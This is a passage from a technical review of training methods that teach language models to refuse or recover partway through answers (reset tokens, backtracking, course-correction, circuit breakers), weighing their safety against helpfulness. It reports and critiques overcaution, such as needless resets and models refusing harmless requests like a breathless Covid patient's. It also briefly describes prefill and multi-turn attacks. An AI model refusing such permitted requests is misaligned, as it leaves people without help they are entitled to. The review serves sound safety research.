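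The evaluation covered five benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, HellaSwag and Winogrande) on four models. The average change per model ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.2, and the largest single loss was 1.2 points. A version that applies the penalty during generation, without retraining, changed most scores by less than two points, but it lowered accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, from 53.3% to 48.6%.

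Bach and colleagues describe general capabilities as fully preserved, but all five benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they reveal little about the model's writing. This matters because the tokens that the base model favoured were mostly punctuation and formatting, including line breaks, opening quotation marks, ellipses and the marker that ends a text. The novelist's dinner scene needs all of these, and a model that misjudged the end marker could cut the scene short or keep writing past its end. The penalty applies only to harmful text during training, so it may never affect her scene, but the paper doesn't report a test of open-ended writing or over-refusal.

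In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues used the method to repair models that had become less safe after ordinary fine-tuning. GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.2% to 73.1% in Qwen-2.5-7B. If the repair again used GSM8K's training problems, these gains mainly reflect training on problems like those in the test.

### Training the rest of the refusal

A model can also begin a refusal and then comply later in the response. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that write code. In its scenario, a company lets customers fine-tune its model, and a customer submits 300 harmful examples. During this fine-tuning, the company adds safety training on eight harmful requests, all paired with the same two-sentence refusal.

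The refusal always starts the response and never follows a harmful opening, so the experiment doesn't test a switch partway through an answer. It does test whether training the later words of a refusal makes a model less helpful. One part of the safety loss, the anchor, keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its response close to their original values. The other part trains the words of the refusal. These are averages over five models:

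| Safety training | XSTest: full refusals (%) | HumanEval: programs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 38.2 |
| Anchor only | 13.6 | 36.7 |
| All refusal tokens, no anchor | 5.8 | 40.7 |
| Anchor and first refusal token | 4.9 | 41.7 |
| Anchor and all refusal tokens | 2.7 | 48.4 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model was trained on the later words of the refusal. Training on those words reduced over-refusal by about two percentage points and raised the share of working programs by almost seven, so in this experiment it seems to have made the models more helpful. Before any fine-tuning, the models' over-refusal rate was 4.3%, and 42.0% of their programs worked.

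The result is fragile, though. Tian and colleagues also tried half and double the weight on the refusal words, and reported average over-refusal of 13.3% and 15.7% respectively, both far worse than training only the first refusal token at the standard weight. For the model DeepSeek-Coder, the rate was 20.1% at half the weight, 0.0% at the standard weight and 23.7% at double. There is no obvious reason why the standard weight should be so much better than both alternatives. All the variants in the table also used a single random seed, so luck may account for much of the advantage. The over-refusal rate counts only full refusals, so it excludes replies that give part of an answer and then refuse the rest.

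## Reset tokens: needless restarts, delay and lost text

A model that apologises halfway through an answer leaves the first half on the page, whereas a model with a reset token can discard it and start again. A false alarm should then do little harm if the second response is as good as the first would have been. It may not be, because the training gives the model no practice at restarting a harmless answer.

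### Learning to reset

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Any-Depth Alignment*) train the model in two stages. Each item of safety data has a harmful request x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. The supervised stage minimises

L = −E[log P(reset, y⁺ | x, prefix(y⁻))] − E[log P(y⁺ | x)],

where prefix(y⁻) is an opening of the unsafe response. The second term is standard refusal training. The first is a recovery example with a reset token in front of the safe response, and the harmful opening again serves only as context.

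The researchers choose where the opening ends by trying random cuts of y⁻ until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labels one unsafe. They want the model to reset soon after the text turns harmful, but not before. This should reduce a problem that Zhao and colleagues suspected in their own data, where some openings were too short to contain any harm. The model can still react to the request alone. The trained Llama-3-8B, when asked for a manifesto urging union workers to violence, reset after writing only the word "Sure," which can't have been the cue.

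When the model finishes, the software returns only the text after the reset token. The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes the second response, which may help it see what to avoid. After a needless reset, however, the same context could lead the model to refuse a harmless request. Among the training examples the model should imitate, resets appear only in replies to harmful requests, and most of those replies presumably go on to refuse. So if the poisoned glass in the novelist's scene set off a reset, the model's training would lead it to expect a refusal next.

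### Rewarding some resets and penalising others

The second stage is DPO on two kinds of preference pair. In the pair for a justified reset, the model should prefer

prefix(y⁻), reset, y⁺ over y⁻.

In the pair for a needless reset, it should prefer

y⁺ over prefix(y⁺), reset, y⁻.

The rejected text in the needless pair begins as a refusal, resets for no reason and then gives the harmful answer. Because it contains two faults, the model can learn to avoid the harmful answer without learning to avoid the needless reset.

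DPO's loss shows how easily this could happen. It depends on

m = β [Δ log P(preferred) − Δ log P(rejected)],

where Δ is the change since preference training began and β is a constant. The strength of each training step is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ), so it weakens as m grows. Both texts share the opening of y⁺, which cancels out. What remains of the rejected text is one reset token and, say, 200 tokens of harmful answer. Suppose training makes each of those 200 tokens 10% less likely and doesn't change the reset token at all. With β = 0.1, one of four values that the researchers tried, m rises to about 2.1, and the push against the reset falls to about a fifth of its initial strength.

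A model that constantly reset and then always wrote something safe would satisfy both kinds of pair. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative in which another safe answer follows the needless reset in the rejected text, but they didn't test it, "for simplicity". Since that ending would be acceptable and the justified pairs would make safe answers after a reset more likely, training would mainly penalise the reset itself.

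The alternative wouldn't directly protect the novelist either, because it would also start from harmful requests. Neither version teaches the model that resetting partway through a harmless answer is wrong. The model has to learn that from the utility data, where resets never appear.

### Helpfulness against matched baselines

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and trained baselines on the same data without resets. The rates of unsafe answers below are percentages of 1,033 harmful requests. The models generated answers with greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 2 classified them as safe or unsafe.

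| Model and training | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: backtracking | Unsafe answers: baseline (%) | Unsafe answers: backtracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, supervised only | 5.05 | 4.88 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, with preference training | 5.20 | 4.96 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised only | 6.67 | 6.82 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, with preference training | 6.68 | 7.12 | 5.2 | 1.5 |

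In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim a fourfold gain in safety for Llama, from a baseline of 6.1%. That figure matches neither of the Llama baselines in their table. With one of those baselines, 5.2%, the gain is about 3.5-fold. The gain is larger at a sampling temperature of 1, where the baseline Llama gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of the requests and the backtracking model to 2.8%. The success rate of a prefill attack fell from 85.0% to 2.6%.

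The researchers conclude that backtracking doesn't make the models less helpful. The table gives no reason to doubt this for Llama. Gemma's grade fell at both stages, by 0.24 points after preference training, so it may have become slightly less helpful. However, MT-Bench averages only 160 grades. If two models' grades for the same question differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average difference is 0.24. Gemma's loss would then be one standard error, and Llama's gain of 0.44 would be less than two. I see no obvious reason why learning to reset would improve a model's answers, so Llama's gain also hints at how much these scores vary by chance.

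The baselines are also less comparable to the backtracking models than they seem. The researchers searched over learning rates, values of β and one or three passes through the supervised data, then separately picked the safest baseline and the safest backtracking model, so the two could have trained for different lengths of time. Because they selected for safety alone, they may also have passed over a backtracking Gemma that was slightly less safe and more helpful.

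About 90% of the training data (12,260 pairs) was utility data from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. The other 1,367 pairs were safety data. In early trials, an even mixture of the two made the models substantially less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for these trials, so we don't know whether the models wrote worse, refused more or reset more. Still, developers evidently can't get more safety from backtracking just by adding safety data.

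### Resets on half of the harmful requests

After the supervised stage, Gemma reset on 2.4% of the harmful requests and Llama on 0.2%. After preference training, the rates were 60.6% and 49.9%. Since the baseline Llama answered only 5.2% of these requests unsafely, most of Llama's resets can't have prevented an unsafe answer, unless backtracking training made its first attempts far worse. Zhang and colleagues also infer from the high rates that the models sometimes reset after safe text, but they don't count how often.

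In one example from the paper, Llama refused a request, called identity theft a serious crime, said it was ending the conversation, and then reset and refused again. In another, it replied that it might not be the best person to write a tutorial on fake news, invited the user to try, reset, and refused more formally. The researchers present this as a correct reset from unsafe text, although it is hard to see what was unsafe about the first reply. In a third, the model wrote lengthy threats from a film director to an actor and never reset.

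When the model replaces one refusal with another, the user loses only time. More importantly, the examples suggest that an alarming request triggers the reset, rather than harmful text in the answer. The novelist's request is also alarming, so it could trigger a reset too.

The models from the supervised stage behave quite differently. After that stage, Llama reset in 66.7% of prefill attacks, where the attacker supplies the opening of the response, but on only 0.2% of plain harmful requests. Attack success fell from 85.6% to 25.2%. Preference training reduced it further to 2.6%, but made resets on plain requests about 250 times as common, even though one of its two kinds of preference pair was meant to discourage needless resets. A developer worried mainly about prefills might reasonably stop after the supervised stage, although that model has little protection against other attacks.

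### Delay and the logit bias

On the harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and lowered the throughput of useful text by about 12%. Llama reset on half of these requests, so each reset must have taken roughly two seconds. The delay was short because the resets came early, but it could be much longer in a long answer. If a model writes 20 tokens per second, a reset 700 tokens into the novelist's scene discards 35 seconds of writing.

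Measuring the wait for the first useful token also assumes that the software shows text immediately if no reset will follow, but the software can't detect a reset in advance. It can display text as the model writes it and risk deleting it in front of the reader, or it can hold the text back until the answer is complete, which delays every answer, including those without a reset.

An operator can make resets rarer without retraining the model by adding a constant b, called a logit bias, to the reset token's raw score. This changes its probability from P to

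P′ = P eᵇ / (1 − P + P eᵇ).

With a bias of b = −5, a reset probability of 90% falls to about 6%, but one of 99.9% falls only to 87%. So a moderate bias removes the less certain resets and leaves most of the near-certain ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama with biases of 0, −5, −10, −15 and −20. A bias of −5 removed most of the delay and left safety about the same. Safety got steadily worse with stronger negative biases, and at −20 the model gave twice as many unsafe answers as with no bias. That would be about 3%, still below the baseline's 5.2%.

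All five points on this trade-off curve come from one trained model, so differences between training runs can't distort it. −5 looks like a better choice than 0, but the curve only compares safety with speed. The researchers didn't repeat MT-Bench at each setting or test refusals of harmless requests, so the curve doesn't show how many answers the resets spoil.

It does allow a rough estimate of how many resets were needed. A bias of −20 multiplies the odds of a reset by about two billionths, so it should prevent nearly all of them. If it did, resetting on 49.9% of requests lowered the share of unsafe answers by only about 1.5 percentage points, or about one useful reset in 33. The true figure could be quite different, because the model may still reset in a few cases where it is very confident, and may refuse in the ordinary way when it can't reset. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor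 of ten, most of the resets were needless.

### Resets on ordinary requests

Zhang and colleagues say the models virtually never reset in evaluations that weren't about safety, but their appendix makes this less certain. When Llama answered OpenAssistant prompts, they found almost no effect on throughput and a small extra delay, which a logit bias can reduce. There would be no such delay if the model never reset. The appendix also plots the reset rate on a scale with a 10% mark, which would be an odd choice for a rate close to zero, and the text gives no figure. Some of these prompts may have been risky, which would justify a few resets. But the utility data also came from OpenAssistant, so the model should reset less on these prompts than on unfamiliar ones.

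The paper doesn't compare the text before and after a needless reset, so it doesn't show how often a good opening is replaced by a refusal. A refusal count would record such a case as an ordinary refusal at the start. The researchers also didn't test harmless prompts that sound harmful, where needless resets seem most likely.

### Deleting only the offending passage

A reset can discard pages of good text because of one bad sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) call this wasteful in *BSAFE* and train the model to replace only the bad part. The model emits a backtrack token, repeats the offending passage, emits a replace token, writes a substitute and continues the answer. The replaced passage can be very short. In one example, an answer about good leaders, the model changes "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident".

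Each safety policy has its own backtrack token, so an operator can apply a logit bias to one policy at a time. A service for crime writers could make backtracking for violence rarer without changing how often the model backtracks for hate speech. Sel and colleagues suggest something similar for medical researchers, but they don't measure the effect.

They tested helpfulness only on GSM8K and MATH, and no score changed by more than half a point. The training data included both benchmarks' training problems, which could easily have hidden any damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) found a good deal of damage on LMSYS, a chat benchmark. With Gemini 2.0 as the judge, a model trained on BSAFE-style data won 28.2% of comparisons, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 71.8%.

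The later paper attributes the problem to the training data. One model had generated the questions, answers, harmful passages and corrections together, and the answers were generic and of lower quality. The mathematics scores did not reflect the lower quality.

In the new method, the model being trained first writes a good answer, and a second step inserts a harmful passage into it. The model then learns to emit one token for the type of violation and another that means "delete the last x tokens", then continue with the original answer. After this change in the training data, it won 49.4% of comparisons, against 50.6% for the ordinary model. Qi and colleagues likewise used the model's own answers as utility data. Giving the number of tokens to delete also saves about 70 tokens per correction, because the model no longer has to repeat the passage.

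One formula in the paper leaves the inserted passage out of the context. Training the model with the formula as written would teach it to delete harmless text, but the omission is probably a mistake.

This design is much less harmful to harmless answers because its training examples continue with the rest of a good answer after a backtrack, while those for a reset token mostly continue with a refusal. A false alarm in the novelist's scene would delete the last few words, and the scene would go on. But those words might be the ones in which the poison goes into the glass, and the model might replace them with something tamer. The novelist would get a complete scene without its central event and might think the model had written it badly. Neither a refusal detector nor a check for truncated answers would catch the change.

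### A direct penalty for needless backtracking

After supervised training, Sel and colleagues use reinforcement learning. A second language model, the critic, reads each finished response and determines the reward.

| Model's behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| No backtrack, safe response | +1 |
| No backtrack, harmful passage | −1 |
| Needless backtrack | −0.5 |
| Justified backtrack, good continuation | +1 |
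| Justified backtrack, unsafe, incoherent or useless continuation | −0.2 |

The model is penalized for a needless backtrack even if what it writes next is safe. Suppose a passage is harmful with probability q and the model's corrections always succeed. Continuing earns an average reward of 1 − 2q, and backtracking earns q − 0.5(1 − q), so backtracking is better only when q is above 3/7, or about 43%.

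The method then depends on the critic's judgment. Sel and colleagues tested the critic on 100 handwritten examples and found it at least 97.6% accurate. However, they describe 43 of these as high in severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low, so all 100 apparently contained a violation. If so, the test did not measure how often the critic objects to harmless text. When it does, the model can earn +1 for an unnecessary deletion. The critic's instructions also set a low bar for violations. One of their examples marks "She often collaborates", said of a nurse, as a violation. By that standard, the critic could also flag ordinary dialogue in a crime novel.

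After reinforcement learning, scores on MMLU, BBH, GSM8K and MATH were within 0.3 points of the original models'. These tests probably wouldn't reveal needless backtracks, because the instructions for inserting harmful passages excluded questions about code and mathematics. The 49.4% win rate comes from the supervised stage. The paper doesn't report the final model's win rate or how often that model backtracks needlessly.

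Some indirect evidence suggests that the newer model's backtracks are better targeted. When Sel and colleagues blocked its backtrack tokens, unsafe responses to harmful chat requests rose from 1% to 18%. Suppressing resets in Zhang and colleagues' Llama raised the rate only from 1.5% to about 3%. The models and requests differ, but in Sel and colleagues' test, about one harmful request in six got a safe response only because the model could backtrack.

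### Correction without deletion

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, train the model to switch from a harmful answer to a safe one partway through, without deleting the text already written. For each of 50,000 harmful requests, they took a full harmful answer and made four shortened copies, ending at punctuation marks about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through. They added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" to each copy and had Llama 2 write the rest. With the original harmful answer and a fully safe one, each request has six responses, ranked by how early they become safe. Every possible pairing of the six is used, which gives 15 pairs per request and 750,000 in total.

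In all 750,000 pairs, the better response is the one that stops being harmful sooner. None of them trains the model to finish a harmless answer. DPO penalises large departures from the original model, which offers some protection, but the training was long, with three passes through the data.

Even so, Xu and colleagues report that the general performance of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B fell by less than 1%. Their benchmarks include MT-Bench and IFEval, so this is better evidence than mathematics scores alone, but the benchmarks don't include harmless prompts that sound alarming. On a false alarm, this method keeps what the model has already written but loses the rest of the response.

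The benefit is also hard to judge, because the models already did well on the paper's own test before this training. Xu and colleagues gave them harmful openings of 10 to 80 tokens and counted how often they turned away from the harmful content within the next 32. Llama 2 did so 61.6% of the time, Qwen2-7B 85.5% and Llama-3-8B 96.3%. Xie and colleagues found that 86.8% of prefill attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded. The two studies used different openings and judges, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap. If Xu and colleagues' counts are more accurate, Qwen2-7B had little room to improve, and the training would not be worth even a small loss of helpfulness.

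## Training that disrupts harmful internal representations

The methods described so far train the model to write something when it should stop, such as "sorry", a reset token or a corrected passage. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers instead alter the internal states from which the model would produce a harmful answer, so that the answer becomes incoherent. If they disrupt a harmless answer by mistake, the user may get nonsense instead of an apology.

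### Two losses on internal states

At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B. Such a state has a direction and a length, like an arrow. Training compares the states of the model with those of a frozen copy of the original, using the loss

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(s, s₀)) + c₂ × ‖u − u₀‖.

Here s and s₀ are the new and original states for the same harmful text, and u and u₀ are the corresponding states for the same harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns harmful states away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, and then has no further effect. The second term, the retain loss, keeps harmless states where they were.

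The weights change over the T steps of training:

c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = αt/2T.

Training starts with all the weight on the disruption loss and ends with equal weight on the disruption and retain losses. The retain loss matters less early on because the model being trained starts out identical to the original, so there is nothing to restore at the first step.

An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers. The harmless data were UltraChat conversations and the prompts from XSTest. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues added refusals to the harmless data for that model. They also included harmful answers without the requests, to target the internal states that produce harmful answers rather than those that produce refusals. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU.

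They applied the first term to the user's words as well as the model's, which made the protection stronger. As a result, the wording of a request can also trigger the disruption before the model has written anything.

### Why the output breaks down

The first term penalises the old direction without specifying a new one, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has countless directions at right angles to it. The later layers learned to process the states that ordinary text produces. Given an unfamiliar state, they still assign a probability to every token, but they may spread the probability over many unrelated tokens. The selected token then becomes part of the text the model must continue, which makes the next prediction even harder.

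In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed this in a related method, RepBend. Their model refused with high confidence to write a deceptive email. When they forced it to start the email, it continued with random, low-confidence tokens. RepBend's loss includes a term that makes the model's internal states for harmful requests more similar, to encourage consistent refusals, but Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still produce gibberish.

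Whether a model refuses or produces gibberish probably depends on where the disruption starts. Llama's harmless training data included refusals directly after harmful requests, so the model could still refuse at that point. But the data contained no examples of refusing halfway through an answer. Zou and colleagues report that, under attack, their models commonly begin a harmful answer and then switch to gibberish before revealing anything dangerous.

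In the novelist's dinner scene, a false trigger might turn the sentence about the glass into a string of unrelated words. The string could continue until the reply reaches its length limit, since the model may not produce the marker that ends a text. She would probably think the service was faulty, because gibberish gives her no reason to suspect that the mention of poison caused the problem. An apology would at least give her a reason to rephrase her request.

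A service can detect the breakdown and hide it from the user. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use rules to spot gibberish in a reasoning model's working, stop the model early and substitute a refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring the internal states for the same purpose. They also mention steering harmful states towards a refusal or the end-of-text marker, but leave both for future work. Steering towards the end-of-text marker would replace gibberish with truncated answers. All of these methods would spare the novelist the gibberish after a false trigger, but she would still lose the rest of her scene.

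Disruption could also make answers shorter without making them less accurate. Lu and colleagues report shorter outputs after training reasoning models with their version of the method, but the evidence is mixed. On the AIME mathematics problems, the average output of a model distilled into Llama fell from 15,672 tokens to 13,311, while that of a model distilled into Qwen rose from 11,047 to 12,960. Neither model's accuracy changed.

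### The original measurements

Zou and colleagues compared their models with the originals and with R2D2, a Mistral model that some of them had earlier helped train against one particular attack. They took 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | MT-Bench | Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests (%) | HellaSwag (%) | WildChat refusals (%) | Average attack success (%) |
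|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 7.60 | 65.4 | 84.8 | 2.0 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 6.00 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 10.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.05 | 68.8 | 78.6 | 2.2 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 76.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The changes on MT-Bench are far too small to separate from chance. HellaSwag, one of the six tests in the average, is a partial exception to the good results. Both models lost about two points on it, a small drop that doesn't show in the averages but is more than chance would explain on a test with about 10,000 questions. HellaSwag is also the closest of the six to a test of fluency, because the model has to pick the most natural continuation of a passage.

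Circuit breakers did much better than R2D2 on both safety and helpfulness, but R2D2 isn't a matched baseline. Zou and colleagues note that it had only supervised fine-tuning, which could partly explain its low MT-Bench score. Its average is lower mostly because of one test, TruthfulQA.

On WildChat, refusals rose from 11 requests to 31 for Llama, which is unlikely to be chance, and from 10 to 17 for Mistral, which could be chance. For the original models, Zou and colleagues looked only for refusal phrases. For the circuit-breaker models, they also counted replies with suspicious perplexity, so those figures should include gibberish as well as refusals, without separating the two. They may also include some unusual but good replies.

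Two changes to the training made attacks less successful but also lowered MT-Bench scores. Removing refusals from the harmless data lowered the average success rate of six attacks on Llama from 2.5% to 0.6%, and its MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7. Pushing Mistral's harmful states towards one fixed random direction lowered attack success from 7.0% to 2.8% and MT-Bench from 7.5 to 7.1. MT-Bench scores are noisy, but both results suggest that stronger disruption makes ordinary answers worse.

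Results outside ordinary chat were similar. Llama's score on a function-calling test rose from 74.8 to 76.0, and a model that also reads images stayed within half a point of its original scores.

### Why later tests found more over-refusal

Soon after the release of the trained Llama model, the blog post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that the model's refusal rate on OR-Bench had risen from 4% to 38.5%. This is compatible with the rise of four points on WildChat, because OR-Bench consists of prompts that sound alarming, while most WildChat requests don't. If one in nine WildChat requests sounded alarming, and the model's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on those and not at all on the others, its overall refusal rate on WildChat would rise by about four points.

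The LessWrong discussion of *breaking circuit breakers* supports this explanation. One commenter's test on 200 WildChat requests gave results similar to Zou and colleagues', but the model was an outlier on OR-Bench. It refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond to a remark about a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked guns, although the original Llama replied sympathetically. The model put these mistaken refusals into words, as one would expect when the request itself triggers the refusal.

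Another commenter objected that the model isn't simply matching words, since it correctly refused a question about putting a boss "to sleep forever" and harmful requests in French. Those refusals show it can recognise harm without an obvious keyword, though a keyword alone might also be enough to trigger a refusal.

The training data can affect over-refusal as much as the method does. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the released model and also retrained circuit breakers on their own data. The XSTest and WildJailbreak figures are compliance rates, so higher is better. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts resemble attempts to get around a model's safety training.

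| Llama-3-8B | XSTest (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts (%) | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
| Released circuit breakers | 85.8 | 52.4 | 8.0 |
| Retrained circuit breakers | 84.4 | 89.2 | 8.6 |
| RepBend | 84.1 | 89.2 | 3.1 |

The released and retrained models are almost equally safe, but the retrained one, whose training data came partly from WildJailbreak, answers far more of the WildJailbreak prompts. The released model does well on XSTest, whose prompts were in its harmless training data. Each model therefore looks good on the kind of alarming prompt that it was trained to keep answering. Three of the four XSTest figures also fit multiples of 1/450, though RepBend's doesn't, so those three may again include the unsafe prompts.

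RepBend did much worse on less familiar tests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, a third group, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), trained it on data from the same three sources that Yousefpour and colleagues used. RepBend refused an average of 76.0% of the prompts in PHTest, FalseReject and the hard subset of OR-Bench, compared with 40.3% for the original Llama. Different settings may explain some of this, because Yousefpour and colleagues warn that RepBend can be sensitive to the weights in its loss, but the choice of test prompts probably explains a large part of it.

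In the same comparison, circuit breakers raised Llama's average refusal rate from 40.3% to 45.2% and Mistral's from 13.5% to 37.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate hardly changed, but its attack success rate also fell only slightly, from 18.1% to 16.9%. Training apparently had little effect on that model, so its low over-refusal isn't evidence that the method preserves helpfulness.

### Separating harmless text from harmful text

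Disruption spreads to harmless text whose internal states resemble those of harmful text. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones by their states. When applied to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the classifiers mostly labelled them harmful. Xue and colleagues likewise found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer in state to its refusal triggers than the ones it accepted.

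X-Boundary adds two things to circuit breakers. Lu and colleagues took up to 500 alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, had GPT-4o answer them, and added the answers to the harmless data. They also added a separation loss,

max(0, cos(r, b₀)),

averaged over pairs of examples. Here r is the trained model's state for a refusal of a harmful request, and b₀ is the original model's state for one of the harmless answers. The loss pushes refusals away from these answers. Lu and colleagues use refusals because they expect the other losses to move most harmful states towards refusals anyway.

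They also trained on harmful answers obtained through attacks spread over several turns. The first figure in each cell is the average refusal rate on four sets of harmless but alarming prompts, and the second is the success rate of one multi-turn attack. Each row from the third onwards adds one element to the row above.

| Training | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
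| Original model | 9.4 / 58.5 | 8.2 / 76.0 | 12.1 / 70.0 |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 17.1 / 36.5 | 12.4 / 63.0 | 24.5 / 46.0 |
| Multi-turn data | 34.8 / 16.5 | 31.0 / 15.5 | 45.6 / 15.0 |
| Harmless answers to alarming prompts | 19.8 / 15.0 | 19.4 / 15.5 | 28.2 / 13.5 |
| Separation loss (X-Boundary) | 14.8 / 16.5 | 11.9 / 17.5 | 19.8 / 16.0 |

Lu and colleagues say that X-Boundary reduces over-refusal by about 20 points for Llama, which is correct compared with circuit breakers trained on the multi-turn data, which had doubled the refusal rate. Compared with circuit breakers trained on single-turn data, the reduction is only 2.3 points. X-Boundary is still much better than the single-turn version because it stops many more multi-turn attacks, but much of its gain in helpfulness comes from undoing the effect of the multi-turn data.

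The harmless answers account for 15 of the 20 points. They helped most on OR-Bench, which supplied their prompts, and much less on XSTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand. The separation loss helped more on XSTest, lowering Qwen's refusal rate from 18.0% to 10.4% after the harmless answers had lowered it from 20.4% to 18.0%. Adding more harmless answers isn't a good substitute for the separation loss. In a separate test without that loss, 500 of them almost cancelled the protection against multi-turn attacks.

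For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the paper's refusal rates average 47.8% with circuit breakers and 7.8% with X-Boundary. The circuit-breaker average may be wrong, because two of the four circuit-breaker figures are identical to those for standard refusal training, which suggests a copying error.

When Zhang and colleagues retested X-Boundary on Llama, it refused 41.8% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, only 3.4 points fewer than circuit breakers, and let through 11.3% of attacks, compared with 7.5% for circuit breakers. On Mistral, it refused ten points fewer of these prompts than circuit breakers and let through 1.7 points more attacks. The retest's training data didn't include Lu and colleagues' multi-turn examples, which probably explains much of why the gain was smaller than in Lu and colleagues' own tests.

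Zhang and colleagues' own method changes circuit breakers in two ways. It gives less weight to harmful examples whose internal states resemble those of alarming but harmless prompts. It also puts a harmful opening before the refusals in the data to be preserved, so that they become examples of recovery. Llama's average refusal rate fell to 25.4%, below the original model's 40.3%, while attack success fell from 13.7% to 8.6%. The improvement in refusals came from OR-Bench and FalseReject, while refusals on PHTest rose by one point.

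The weighting may help partly by weakening the disruption. The weights in each batch add up to one, and the published formula also divides the total by the batch size. If the code follows the formula, the paper's batch size of four would make the disruption of harmful text only a quarter as strong as it would be if every weight were one. A developer might then get some of the same benefit by lowering c₁.

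The recovery examples might explain why the model refused less than it did before training, which weaker disruption can't. They preserve refusals that follow a harmful opening, which could make it easier for the model to drop needless refusals at the start. They might also help it stop coherently instead of producing gibberish when something mid-answer triggers the disruption. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how the two changes affect long harmless answers, so it is unclear whether the novelist would get a complete scene or a refusal partway through.

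Other researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of text more directly. The circuit-breaker loss has no term for keeping harmless states away from harmful ones, so *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) adds one. It also gives harmful states a target to move towards, which might make the model's output more consistent. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* separates the two before safety training, because it traces over-refusal to similarities that the base model learned during pretraining. Its experiments reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, but they used public benchmarks and models of limited size.

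A model that learns when to refuse from short questions may still refuse other kinds of harmless text. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) proposes that no single direction in a model's internal states captures over-refusal across tasks, and finds partial support in earlier work. If so, training could separate the internal states for refusals from those for answers to OR-Bench questions, yet leave refusals close to a long murder scene. Developers would then need to include such scenes in the harmless data and test whether the model can finish them.

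## Comparison with standard refusal training

Developers already train models to refuse at the start of a response. Training them to refuse partway through as well is worthwhile only if the added protection justifies whatever further helpfulness the models lose.

A fair comparison needs two models that start from the same base model and train for the same time on the same harmful requests and harmless data, mixed in the same proportion. Only the position of the refusals should differ. The researcher should also test both models with the same system prompt and sampling settings.

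The two models may still differ in both safety and helpfulness, which makes them hard to compare. One solution is to adjust the training until both are equally safe, then compare their helpfulness. This is usually impossible for prefill attacks, because standard refusal training gives so little protection against them. The alternative is to compare safety at equal helpfulness. Xie and colleagues came close to doing this, since the two kinds of training led to almost identical average MT-Bench grades.

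Many papers instead compare the trained model with the original release. The measured difference then includes the effect of extra fine-tuning, but the comparison is useful to someone who has a finished model and wants to know what another round of training will do to it.

### Differences by method

In the table, "nearly" marks baselines that don't quite match. DeRTa's baseline had twice as many harmful requests, and the reset-token baselines may have been trained for a different length of time. Each change is in points on that test's own scale, so the sizes aren't comparable across tests.

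| Method | Baseline | Matched? | Change in helpfulness | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, four models | Standard refusals | Yes | MT-Bench −0.01 on average | Fewer in two models, more in two |
| "Sorry" at every token (DeRTa) | Standard refusals | Nearly | AlpacaEval −0.65 on average | XSTest +45.2 (one model) |
| Reset token | Same data, no resets | Nearly | MT-Bench −0.24 (Gemma), +0.44 (Llama) | Not tested |
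| Deleting only the bad passage | Ordinary instruction-tuned model | Unclear | 49.4% of wins, against 50.6% | Not tested |
| Recovery examples, Llama 2 | Original model | No | AlpacaEval −2.3 | Not tested |
| Recovery examples, Gemma-2-9B | Original model | No | Not tested | XSTest −1.2 |
| Recovery with weighted refusal words | Original model | No | HellaSwag −0.4 (Llama), −2.9 (Gemma) | Unclear |
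| Correction without deletion | Original model | No | Loss of less than 1% | Not tested |
| Penalty on selected tokens | Original model | No | −0.3 to +0.2 on multiple-choice tests | Not tested |
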